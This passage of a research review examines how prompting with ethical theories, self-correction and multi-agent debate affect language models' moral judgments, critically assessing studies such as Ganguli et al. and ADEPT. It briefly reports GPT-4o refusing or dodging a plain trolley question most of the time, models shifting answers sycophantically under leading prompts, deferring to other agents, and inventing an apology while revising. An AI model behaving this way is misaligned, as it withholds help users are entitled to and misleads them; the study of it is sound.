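To avoid needing a special prompt for every question, Chakraborty and colleagues also tried distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Their teachers were LLaMA-3.3 70B and Mistral Large, and the student was LLaMA-3.2 3B.

The teacher received a case together with its correct label and wrote an argument for that label, using either the theory prompt or the first-principles prompt. The student then trained on 40,000 such arguments for Value Kaleidoscope, 882 for UniMoral and 18,164 for ETHICS. The training minimised

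$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which makes the teacher's text more probable. The second measures how much the student's reasoning differs in meaning from the teacher's, so the student gets some credit for making the same point in other words.

The student improved on all three test sets, most with first-principles arguments. However, the experiment compared it with the same model before training. A student trained on bare labels would probably have improved too, so the experiment does not show that the arguments helped. The test cases also came from the same datasets as the training cases.

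The teachers' arguments are rationalisations, because the verdict came first. Chakraborty and colleagues correctly point out in defense that human annotators often explain a label someone else has chosen, but a large model that received the wrong label would probably write a fluent argument for it too. One of the paper's published examples concerns whether well-being supports removing a tumor. Before distillation, the student's explanation began with the phrase "removing a tumor from a tumor" and ended by opposing the operation. After distillation, the student reached a better verdict, but its explanation repeated the old one almost word for word, including that phrase, and then added a few sentences in favor of the operation.

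### Do models follow the theory in the prompt?

Ding and colleagues gave fourteen models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, 27 variants of the trolley problem. In the original problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Nine versions of the prompt named a theory or value, such as utilitarianism, deontology or family loyalty, and a tenth named none. The models gave 378 answers to each version, and the researchers checked by hand whether each explanation contradicted the model's answer.

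When the prompt included deontology, about 53 of 378 answers (14 percent) conflicted with their explanations, compared with 8 percent with no theory and 5 percent with utilitarianism. In Ding and colleagues' view, models prompted with deontology often cite a rule against harming innocent people but then choose by consequences when the stakes are high. Models favored pulling the lever in 63 percent of answers with deontology and 66 percent with no theory, so the instruction had little effect on the overall pattern of decisions, although it changed the explanations.

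The 14 percent may understate how often models abandon the theory, because a model that is prompted with deontology but pulls the lever and explains that five lives outweigh one counts as consistent. Some of the contradictions may instead reflect confusion about the cases, a few of which are jokes. In one, the player is a reincarnated being who will live forever, and there is no stated choice. Other contradictions may have arisen because the required format put the answer before the explanation. Some of the figures also need caution, since the paper's main text reports that only egoism and family loyalty led models to go along with a bribe, while its appendix gives a rate of 41 percent for utilitarianism.

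*Structured Moral Reasoning* prints six answers to UniMoral dilemmas produced with Schwartz's values and care ethics. Five of them make a similar slip by appealing to some other theory, for example by reporting what "a utilitarian would argue". These six examples cannot show how common the slip is, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the method.

A model might also apply a theory in one version of a dilemma and drop it in the next. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this with three small models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). They wrote four scenarios and, for each one, three prompts in the spirit of each of three theories, deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, without naming the theory. A Gemini model and human annotators helped them translate the answers into modal logic, a formal language for what is necessary, possible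 or obligatory. They then looked for contradictions between pairs of answers.

In one scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For this scenario, seven of the nine pairs of answers to the deontological prompts conflicted, which is the 78 percent in the paper's abstract. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for deontology and 7 of 36 for utilitarianism.

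These numbers probably overstate the problem. One deontological prompt about the dying woman stated that lying to her violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another stated that telling her the truth puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both ended with "Is this morally correct?" These leading questions push toward opposite answers, so a model that changes its answer may be showing sycophancy rather than a poor grasp of deontology. The standard for consistency was also strict. In one published pair of answers, Llama wrote first that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and later that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a mismatch, though many people would say both in the same conversation.

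A stronger case from the same paper concerns a library budget. Llama said it was morally correct to send resources to small rural branches, but when the prompt stressed efficiency, it wrote that favoring the busy branches could be justified. A utilitarian could hold both views only if the facts had changed, and the two prompts did make different claims about what would produce the most benefit. So even here it is hard to tell whether the model stopped applying the theory consistently or changed its answer because of those claims.

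### How much depends on the wording?

A theory prompt changes the wording of a question as well as its content, and wording alone can have large effects. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem to four OpenAI models without mentioning any theory. When he wrote "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "yes" 14 percent of the time. When he described the scenario instead of naming it, GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. Most of the difference came from non-answers, since GPT-4o refused or avoided a clear answer to the first wording 69 percent of the time. Its low rate of "yes" therefore mostly reflected unwillingness to give advice rather than a moral objection to pulling the lever.

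Himmelreich also tested the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge. GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing 7 percent of the time when asked "Should I push?" and 92 percent when asked whether pushing is morally permissible. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, but few people who think pushing is permissible would be so reluctant to recommend it. The reasoning models were steadier on the trolley problem, where o3-mini chose to pull the lever every time in all four wordings. On the footbridge, its rate of "yes" answers ranged from 2 to 71 percent.

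Even the same wording gave different results on different days. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30 percent of the time on March 5, 2026 and 14 percent of the time nine days later, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version. Himmelreich suspects a change in the surrounding software, such as the safety filters.

Given swings this large, a gain of 4 or 7 points from a single wording is weak evidence for the theory in the prompt. Averaging over twelve models and four datasets partly cancels out random effects, but every model received the same wording. If the phrase "fundamental truths" makes models answer more decisively, the average will include that effect too. Writing each prompt in five or ten ways and reporting the spread would show how much of the gain comes from the method. Libert and colleagues did this for their simulated jobs and found that rewording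 had a very large effect.

### Better judgment or different vocabulary?

Theory prompts change models' decisions as well as their vocabulary. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, models pulled the trolley lever in 82 percent of cases when prompted with utilitarianism and in 31 percent when prompted with family loyalty. Asked whether to save a best friend at the cost of five strangers, they chose the friend 81 percent of the time with family loyalty and 13 percent with fairness. Naming a theory in the prompt can therefore help a user who wants to know what that theory implies, at least for theories that give clear instructions.

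Steering a model is different from improving it, though. Telling a model to judge the pharmacist's case as a utilitarian settles in advance whether anything besides outcomes matters, which is the question that makes the case hard. A prompt with several theories avoids this, but then the model has to weigh them, and the theories include no method for doing so.

The evidence so far suggests that the useful part of these prompts is the request to work through a case before answering. First-principles reasoning, which lists no duties or values, raised scores by about twice as much as the theory prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues never tested a theory without a value system, because they considered the two inseparable, so their results cannot isolate what care ethics contributed. A fair test would compare a theory prompt with an equally long prompt that has the same steps but no ethical content,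 and with a prompt using a theory that does not fit the case. If all three raised scores by the same amount, the theory's content would not explain the improvement.

These experiments also didn't test whether a theory helps a model notice relevant considerations, which seems to be where it is most likely to help. Thinking like a deontologist, for example, might lead a model to notice a pharmacist's earlier promise to report losses, but the experiments all graded verdicts or the consistency between answers and explanations. A test with rubrics, such as *MoReBench*, could measure what a model notices. Because rubrics can reward an answer for merely mentioning a consideration, evaluators would also have to remove that consideration from the case and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

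Asking for reasons may help current models less than it helped the twelve that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, because reasoning models already write out their thinking before they answer. That thinking does not guarantee better moral judgment. When Ding and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen model with and without its reasoning mode, reasoning made it 7 points more likely to pull the lever but brought its decisions no closer to those of the public.

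## Can a model correct its own moral mistakes?

Another way to improve a model's answers without training it is to have it correct its own mistakes, usually by criticising each answer and then revising it, sometimes for several rounds. Self-correction clearly improves answers on tests of stereotyping and offensive language, but there is much less evidence that it helps with moral dilemmas. Small models often fix an answer without being able to identify what was wrong with it.

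A request for revision can be a general instruction or specific feedback. A general instruction, such as "make sure your answer is fair", gives the model a goal and leaves it to find any fault. Feedback identifies the fault, as in "You assumed that the colleague sold the medicine, and nothing in the question says so." It usually requires a person or another model to notice the problem first.

### Telling a model to avoid bias

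The first strong evidence came from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The researchers asked each question alone, then with an instruction to avoid bias, and then with that instruction plus a step in which the model wrote out how to avoid bias before answering.

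The first experiment used BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book an Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The text does not say, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The bias score is 0 for a model with no bias and 1 for a model whose definite answers all fit the stereotype. The score stayed near 0 in small models and rose to about 0.20 in larger ones. In the 175-billion-parameter model, the instruction cut the score by about 43 percent, and the instruction plus reasoning cut it by about 84 percent. The models still answered well when the text did settle the question, so they were not simply answering "unknown" every time.

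In the second experiment, models filled in a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse. Without an instruction, their use of female pronouns correlated at about 0.6 with the share of women in each occupation. In the largest model, an instruction to avoid stereotypes combined with reasoning brought the correlation close to 0, and an instruction to match the employment statistics brought it close to 1. Ganguli and colleagues took no position on which result was better.

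In the third experiment, models answered whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and only the student's race varied. Without any instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students. When it received the instruction and reasoned before answering, it was 7 points more likely to admit them. The instruction was to make recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student", so the model overcorrected, although Ganguli and colleagues note that favoring a disadvantaged group may be justified in some contexts.

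"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" concludes that this capacity emerges at 22 billion parameters and typically grows with size and preference training. The pronoun experiment is the best evidence for the threshold, because the instruction to avoid bias lowered the correlation between pronoun choice and occupational gender statistics only in models of at least that size. BBQ is weaker evidence because the smaller models had almost no bias to correct.

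These tests measure stereotyping and discrimination, and none involves a hard dilemma like the pharmacist's. They also don't cover the full self-correction loop, since the instruction came with the question and the model never revised an earlier answer.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, later lowered the size threshold. They tested seven models on the pronoun task and four BBQ categories. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters and careful safety training, benefited from the instruction, and on BBQ it beat Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. But when the researchers told the models to give biased answers, the 7-billion and 70-billion Llama models became less fair on every test. Becoming fairer or less fair on request shows that a model can follow instructions, which is useful, but not that it can recognise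 a moral mistake.

### What "superficial" means

Guangliang Liu and Kristen Johnson, then both at Michigan State University, also wrote most of the papers that question self-correction, with various co-authors. Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, tested Mistral 7B on the pronoun task, BBQ, and RealToxicity, which asks a model to continue a text without offensive language. General instructions improved the results on all three. They also measured how highly the model ranked the correct answer, and concluded that instructions help most when that answer is already near the top. But its average rank differed little between successful and failed self-corrections. For BBQ questions about age, it was 2.46 when self-correction succeeded and 2.79 when it failed. For religion,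 the averages were 2.68 and 2.73. These questions have three options, so if the ranks run from 1 to 3, the correct answer was on average closer to last than first even in the successful cases.

The same paper introduced the hypothesis that moral self-correction is superficial, meaning that the model changes its output without recognising what was wrong and with little change to the signs of bias inside it. To look for those signs, the researchers measured how close the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next) were to patterns associated with toxic or biased text. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, scores on RealToxicity ranged from about 0.98 to 1.03. On the pronoun task, an instruction that gave away the correct answer produced perfect accuracy, but traces of bias remained in the hidden states.

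It is unclear how much this measurement shows. Someone who recognises a stereotype and rejects it still has the stereotype in mind, so a trace of the stereotype in the hidden states does not mean that the model failed to reject it.

The model's answers on RealToxicity are easier to interpret. In one example, the model wrote that a soccer player had been suspended for calling the opposing team "a bunch of cowards". When told to revise this, it kept the phrase and added that many people had found the remark toxic and that the player had apologised. The researchers saw similar behavior in 87 percent of 300 sampled prompts. This example is weak, though, because a news report may reasonably quote an insult, and the invented apology seems a worse fault.

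### Can models find the fault and use feedback?

A model that corrects a mistake because it understands the mistake should also be able to say what it was. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They asked Mistral 7B which social group a BBQ question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias, the model did worse after a round of self-correction than when asked directly. On RealToxicity, they asked it to choose the less toxic of two of its own answers from the same conversation. Its rate of correct choices was lower than its rate of success at making its answers less toxic, though two answers from one conversation may be nearly identical and so hard to tell apart.

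A stronger DeepSeek model also commented on the answers without giving the solution. The table shows Mistral's results after the last round. The BBQ figures are averages over eleven categories.

| Method | BBQ accuracy (percent) | Toxicity score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.9 | 0.053 |
| General instruction | 95.0 | 0.043 |
| General instruction and written reasoning | 98.9 | 0.043 |
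| Outside feedback | 99.2 | 0.022 |
| Outside feedback and written reasoning | 99.3 | 0.029 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, feedback beat the general instruction on all twelve tasks and roughly halved the toxicity score. These results suggest that models can use outside feedback effectively, although Liu and colleagues conclude that they cannot. The researchers base this conclusion mostly on the hidden states, where adding feedback to the conversation had little effect, and on signs that the model followed its own written reasoning more closely than the feedback. A fairer summary is that the models benefited from feedback but did not combine it well with their own reasoning.

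*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, gives clearer evidence that correction and diagnosis are separate. The researchers took BBQ questions on which self-correction had succeeded and asked the model whether the text stereotyped a particular group. The model answered this yes-or-no question correctly 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

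They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on short texts about such situations. Texts that described the situation and the fair action, such as treating men and women equally, improved self-correction. Leaving out the sentence that named the stereotype gave the best results in nine of ten experiments. Training for correction improved diagnosis in five experiments and worsened it in the other five. Liu and colleagues call this a conflict between the two abilities, but an even split could just as well mean that they are mostly unrelated.

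### Do more rounds help?

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeated general instructions for five to ten rounds, mostly with Zephyr 7B. Toxicity fell until it levelled off after about six rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions about bias, the model reached its best score in the first round and stayed there.

They explain this with a simple model in which a text activates a moral or an immoral "concept" $c$ in the hidden states:

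$$p(y_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{c} p(y_t \mid c, x_t)\, p(c \mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the whole conversation up to round $t$, including the repeated instructions, and $y_t$ is the next answer. If the instructions make the moral concept very likely, the answers no longer come from a mixture of the two concepts, so they vary less and the model becomes more certain. In line with this, a simple classifier given the change in hidden states predicted with 83 percent accuracy whether the model's uncertainty would fall.

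The stability depends on the instructions staying the same. When the researchers inserted an immoral instruction in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the hidden states moved sharply toward toxicity, even though all the earlier instructions had been moral. Convergence also doesn't mean the final answer is right. Greater certainty is harmless on BBQ, where "unknown" is always correct in these tests, but a model can also become more certain of a poor judgment.

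Tests on larger models and more varied moral questions give little reason for optimism about generic critique-and-revise loops. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompting methods on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The questions came from ETHICS, a collection of Reddit disputes, and 200 pairs of ETHICS cases that differ by a small edit. A critique-and-revise prompt did significantly worse than two shorter methods, one asking the model to make a plan and carry it out and the other giving five worked examples with brief reasons. On ETHICS, the longer prompts often used more than 2,500 tokens per question and sometimes about 13,000, while the best short prompts used 642 for GPT-4.1 and 459 for Claude.

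The worked examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, which gave that method an advantage the planning prompt lacked. The experiment also used only one version of the critique prompt and graded only verdicts, so a model could have improved its reasons without raising its score. Thomas and colleagues rightly limit their conclusion to the prompts they tested.

### Training a model to diagnose and rewrite

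If correction and diagnosis are separate, developers can try to train them together. In January 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, proposed two procedures for doing this. The short one has the model look for openly offensive words and explain how a revision removes them. The long one is for remarks whose offense is only implied, such as a suggestion to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home. It goes through five steps:

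1. List the actions that the reply mentions or implies.
2. Work out their consequences.
3. Connect those consequences to basic moral concerns, such as care or loyalty.
4. Judge whether the reply respects those concerns.
5. Identify which actions to change or remove, and explain why the revised reply is better.

An existing model wrote out these steps for thousands of examples, and the researchers fine-tuned three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on its output. Training on a model's rewritten answers is an older idea, which Ganguli and colleagues had also suggested, but the written diagnosis is new. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

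| Test | Direct request to revise | Fine-tuning without reasoning | Short procedure | Long procedure | Both procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.187 | 0.491 | 0.037 | 0.045 | not tested |
| BBQ, gender (percent correct) | 59.5 | 74.6 | 99.1 | 89.2 | not tested |
| BBQ, nationality (percent correct) | 62.7 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 89.7 | not tested |
| BBQ, disability (percent correct) | 67.8 | 72.4 | 96.7 | 91.4 | not tested |
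| Harmful replies (percent corrected) | 50.5 | 88.3 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 90.5 |

The gains are large, and neither BBQ nor the harmful replies were in the training data. But Chen and colleagues write that the long procedure does best on BBQ, while in their published scores the short one does better for every model and every kind of bias. The short procedure's lead fits poorly with their explanation, because BBQ questions rarely contain offensive words for it to find.

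The short procedure produced the best corrections, but its diagnoses were of little use to other models. When the researchers gave the diagnoses to other models as feedback on BBQ, those from the long procedure led to 89 to 94 percent accuracy and those from the short one to only 59 to 76 percent. The training was supposed to remove this mismatch between corrections and diagnoses.

Another test supports the method better. The researchers replaced the faults that the 3-billion-parameter model had identified with random ones and measured how similar its revised reply was to the original fault. Similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for the short procedure and from 0.66 to 0.72 for the long one. The model left more of the offensive material in place when its diagnosis was wrong, so the diagnosis affected the rewriting. None of these tests required the model to weigh one moral consideration against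 another.

### What a critique can add to the pharmacist's case

Suppose a pharmacist tells a model that a colleague took medicine for an uninsured relative, and the model replies, "Report him today. He has been selling medicine while patients go without." She asks it to check whether this is fair. In a good critique, the model would point out that nobody has said he sold any medicine and that she doesn't know whether patients went short. It might add that its answer ignored the option of talking to him first. The revised answer could then be, "Check the stock records today and talk to him. If any patient went without, report him."

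This revision is a real improvement because it removes two unsupported claims and adds an option the model had overlooked. The model made these changes using only the question and what it had learned in training. A superficial revision would have kept the verdict and the accusation and added a sentence about how hard the situation must be for everyone.

However good the critique is, it cannot establish whether a patient went without medicine. Let $F$ be that fact, $q$ the question and $c$ the critique. The model writes $c$ from $q$ and its existing knowledge, so for the model

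$$P(F \mid q, c) = P(F \mid q).$$

The critique can remind the model of something it failed to use, but it contains no new evidence about the hospital. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, similarly argues that a model's own criticism cannot fill gaps in its knowledge. If the hospital has an unusual rule that staff must report any loss within 24 hours, the model may advise the pharmacist to wait too long, and a second or third round of checking will not reveal the rule.

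More rounds of self-critique could make the answer worse. A model that repeatedly checks whether it has been fair to the colleague may change "we don't know whether patients were harmed" to "there is no sign that patients were harmed", which sounds more reassuring although nobody has looked at the records. New information from the pharmacist, such as "two patients left without their prescriptions on Tuesday", would do more to correct the answer than further critiques.

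## Does debate among ethical frameworks produce better judgments?

A model that criticises its own answer works from the same knowledge and habits that produced it. Debate adds other agents, which are separate runs of one or more models, and the agents read and answer each other's arguments. If one agent overlooks a relevant promise, another may bring it up. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that debate often changes moral verdicts, but they don't show that the new verdicts are better. The outcome can also depend on which agent speaks first.

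### Who debates, and how the debate ends

Some researchers give every agent an ethical framework, while others give one to a single agent. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two agents debate how to allocate clinical resources. One follows a named theory, such as utilitarianism, care ethics or libertarianism, and the other has no ethical instructions. The case stays the same, so the researchers attribute differences in the allocation to the theory.

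Researchers can also give debating agents a verdict to defend, or a moral profile made up of traits such as political ideology and personality. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had four older models choose between two options in Chinese-language scenarios, then debate an opponent that defended the rejected option. After two rounds, each model judged again, which showed how firmly it held its choice.

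Agents without an assigned view may be models from different companies or copies of one model. Copies give different answers only because models generate text partly at random.

A debate can end when the agents agree or when they vote. In *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026), three agents representing stakeholders debated for five rounds, then accepted or rejected a proposal that a moderator had written to accommodate all three.

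In some systems, a judge model decides the outcome of the debate. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system in which the judge's ethical framework is an explicit setting. This makes the choice of theory visible but doesn't avoid it, because a utilitarian judge still decides on utilitarian grounds after hearing a deontologist's arguments. Voting involves a similar choice. Giving one vote each to a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist treats the three theories as equally credible, and adding a care ethicist reduces each theory's share of the vote from a third to a quarter.

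### One round on the pharmacist's case

Suppose three agents discuss the case of the pharmacist whose colleague took medicine for an uninsured relative. The question includes the pharmacist's earlier promise to report any losses. Each agent first judges the case alone.

The utilitarian agent recommends a private conversation and no report, because the relative needs the medicine, the colleague could lose his job, and no patient seems to have suffered. The deontological agent recommends reporting the colleague, because he took what was not his and she gave her word. The virtue-ethics agent recommends that she speak to him today, because an honest and kind person would neither hide the theft nor go behind a friend's back.

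The agents then read one another's answers. The deontological agent objects that nobody has checked the stock records, so the utilitarian agent cannot assume that no patient went short. The utilitarian agent must accept this because its own theory gives great weight to patient harm. It now recommends checking the records and reporting him only if someone went without. It also points out that a promise to report losses does not forbid talking to him first. The deontological agent agrees to talking to him first, provided that the report follows the same day. The virtue-ethics agent supports that plan, which wins the vote two to one.

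The exchange clearly helped by getting the utilitarian agent to drop an unsupported assumption. But the objection was about evidence, so an agent with no ethical theory could have raised it. Deontology contributed more directly by drawing attention to the promise, which a utilitarian agent might have overlooked. The vote is harder to interpret because the utilitarian agent still thinks a report might do more harm than good if no patient went short, and neither of the other agents answered that argument.

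### A panel of theories on a ventilator shortage

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a system called ADEPT that runs this kind of debate with six agents, all using OpenAI's o3 model. In his test case, a regional health system in England expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has only 32. The agents make opening statements, reply to each other and vote by secret ballot on four rules:

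- **Reassessment:** ventilators go to the patients most likely to survive, and a committee may move one to another patient if its user gets worse.
- **Lottery:** the same ranking applies, but a lottery breaks ties and gives an extra ticket to people from the most deprived areas and to frontline health staff.
- **No withdrawal:** the committee ranks patients once and never takes a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
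- **Essential workers:** these workers get an extra point in the ranking, and reassessment applies.

Zohny ran two debates. In the second, he replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal adviser.

| Agent | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
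| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | not present |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | not present |
| Deontologist | not present | No withdrawal |
| Legal adviser | not present | Lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two in both debates, with different supporters. According to the paper's abstract, the new members changed the final positions of all four agents who took part in both debates. However, the disability-rights advocate, one of those four, voted the same way both times.

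The consequentialist's change of vote is the most interesting. In the first debate, it estimated that reassessment would save six to nine more people than rules without it. In the second, it concluded that lost public trust, lawsuits and trauma among staff outweighed the extra survivors. A consequentialist should count such effects, so the legal adviser's arguments may have improved its reasoning. But Zohny points out that the agent never explained where its new figures came from, and calls its reasoning "adaptively convenient".

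ADEPT is a demonstration, and its two debates do not measure whether debate improves judgments. Zohny ran each panel once, and o3's answers vary between runs, so the first panel might have voted differently in a repeat. He acknowledges that two debates are too few to establish the system's typical behavior. He judges success by the variety of justifications, how easily people can trace them, and whether the results change with the panel's membership. Repeated runs with the same panel would show how much of the change in votes between panels was due to chance.

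### Do moral profiles change the result?

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied more debates with simpler agents. It used 131 Reddit disputes about relationships on which human annotators disagreed, and 500 profiles combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played these characters and rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the other people). Pairs that disagreed then debated for up to five turns.

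Political ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Libertarian-left characters blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right characters the most. Libertarian characters also reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, as did characters described as open or agreeable. Some of these agreeable characters were easier to persuade, so agreement is partly a result of the personalities the researchers chose.

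The models also grew more confident in their ratings during the debates, whether or not they changed them. This is a reason to doubt that confidence shows a debate has settled a question, since an agent that ignored every objection may sound as sure as one that answered them.

Giving an agent a personal stake in a dispute had an even clearer effect. GPT-4o gave an average rating of 2.72 as an outsider, 3.30 when it imagined itself as the narrator, and 1.82 when it imagined itself as the narrator's opponent. Agents in such roles may be good at presenting each side's case, but the result of a vote among them mostly depends on which parties are represented.

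### Who gives way, and who speaks first

The largest study of moral debate, *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), compares ways of organising the conversation. It uses the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement among commenters on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

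In the parallel protocol, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and answered again, until they agreed or had completed four rounds. The models had instructions to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement. The table shows percentages of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
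| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT-4.1 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | 17.4 | GPT-4.1 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

The debates were more lopsided than these figures suggest, because the figures include cases where the models agreed at once and had nothing to revise. When Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about 83 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 9 percent. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of 464 debates. GPT-4.1 had cleared the narrator in about four fifths of its first answers, so much of the apparent agreement came from the other model adopting GPT-4.1's usual verdict.

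In the sequential protocol, the models spoke in turn, so the second could read the first's verdict before giving its own. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 now usually deferred to it, and nearly 90 percent of their debates ended in the first round, compared with about 40 percent when GPT-4.1 spoke first. With three models, the order also affected the verdicts. GPT-4.1 led the group to clear the narrator in more than 70 percent of dilemmas when it spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

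Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies with a statistical model. The probability that model $m$ gives verdict $v$ on dilemma $d$ in round $r$ rises with the score

$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\, n^{\text{prev}}_{v} + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\, n^{\text{within}}_{v}.$$

The first two terms capture the model's usual preferences and the features of the dilemma. The term with $\alpha_m$ is inertia, the effect of the model's own last verdict. The last two measure conformity, the effect of other agents' verdicts in earlier rounds and earlier in the same round, where each $n$ counts the agents that gave verdict $v$. GPT-4.1 tended to keep a verdict once it had given one, but before that it was easily influenced by other agents. If it had already given a verdict, the odds that it would give it again were about 8 times higher. Each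 agent that gave a verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by about 9. For Claude, each such agent multiplied the odds by 1.03, which is practically no effect.

By contrast, Liu, Song and colleagues found that reversing the order of speakers made no significant difference to confidence or agreement, probably because every agent had given a rating before hearing the others. They did not test whether the order affected which verdict won. Developers who want to limit the first speaker's influence should probably collect every agent's verdict before showing it any others.

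Instructions also affect the models' verdicts. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often. By their own figures, failures to agree fell from 9.4 to 6.2 percent for Claude and GPT-4.1, and from 17.4 to 7.3 percent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, although they write that agreement did not become more common. The instruction to take part in a debate also changed Gemini's verdicts. It cleared the narrator in about 27 percent of cases when it judged alone and in about 51 percent of its first answers in a debate, before it had read any opposing argument.

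Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and note that newer reasoning models have replaced the ones they tested. Their dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so the results show how verdicts changed but not whether they improved.

### Do the agents make independent mistakes?

The argument for debate is that an opponent has a reason to look for errors that the first speaker missed. It works only if the opponent does not make the same errors. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a case has a right verdict and each of three agents finds it 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is right with probability

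$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Now suppose that 80 percent of the time all three agents simply give the same judgment, because they are copies with the same training, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. The majority is then right with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.784 = 0.717$, so most of the gain from voting is lost. Discussion could help where voting does not, since one agent may persuade the others, but the agents cannot correct a mistake they all share.

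Copies given different theories emphasise different considerations, but they still have the same knowledge of the world and may fill gaps in a case in the same way. This seems to have happened in ADEPT. The lottery rule's text does not mention withdrawing ventilators, yet agents in both debates supported the rule because they thought it ruled out taking a ventilator from one patient to save another. Zohny's summary of the result repeats this reading. The agents may have reasonably inferred it from the contrast with the other rules, but an independent reader might have asked whether it was true.

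In the pharmacist's case, all three agents might overlook that the relative could be taking the medicine without a doctor's supervision. This matters under all three theories, but it would come up in their debate only if at least one agent thought of it.

Discussion among copies of one model can also shift their judgments in the same direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, judging alone and in groups of two or three copies that discussed each case for six rounds. The models rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, groups gave higher ratings than single models. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given level by an estimated 1.8 (0.594 in log-odds). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas,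 such as the trolley lever.

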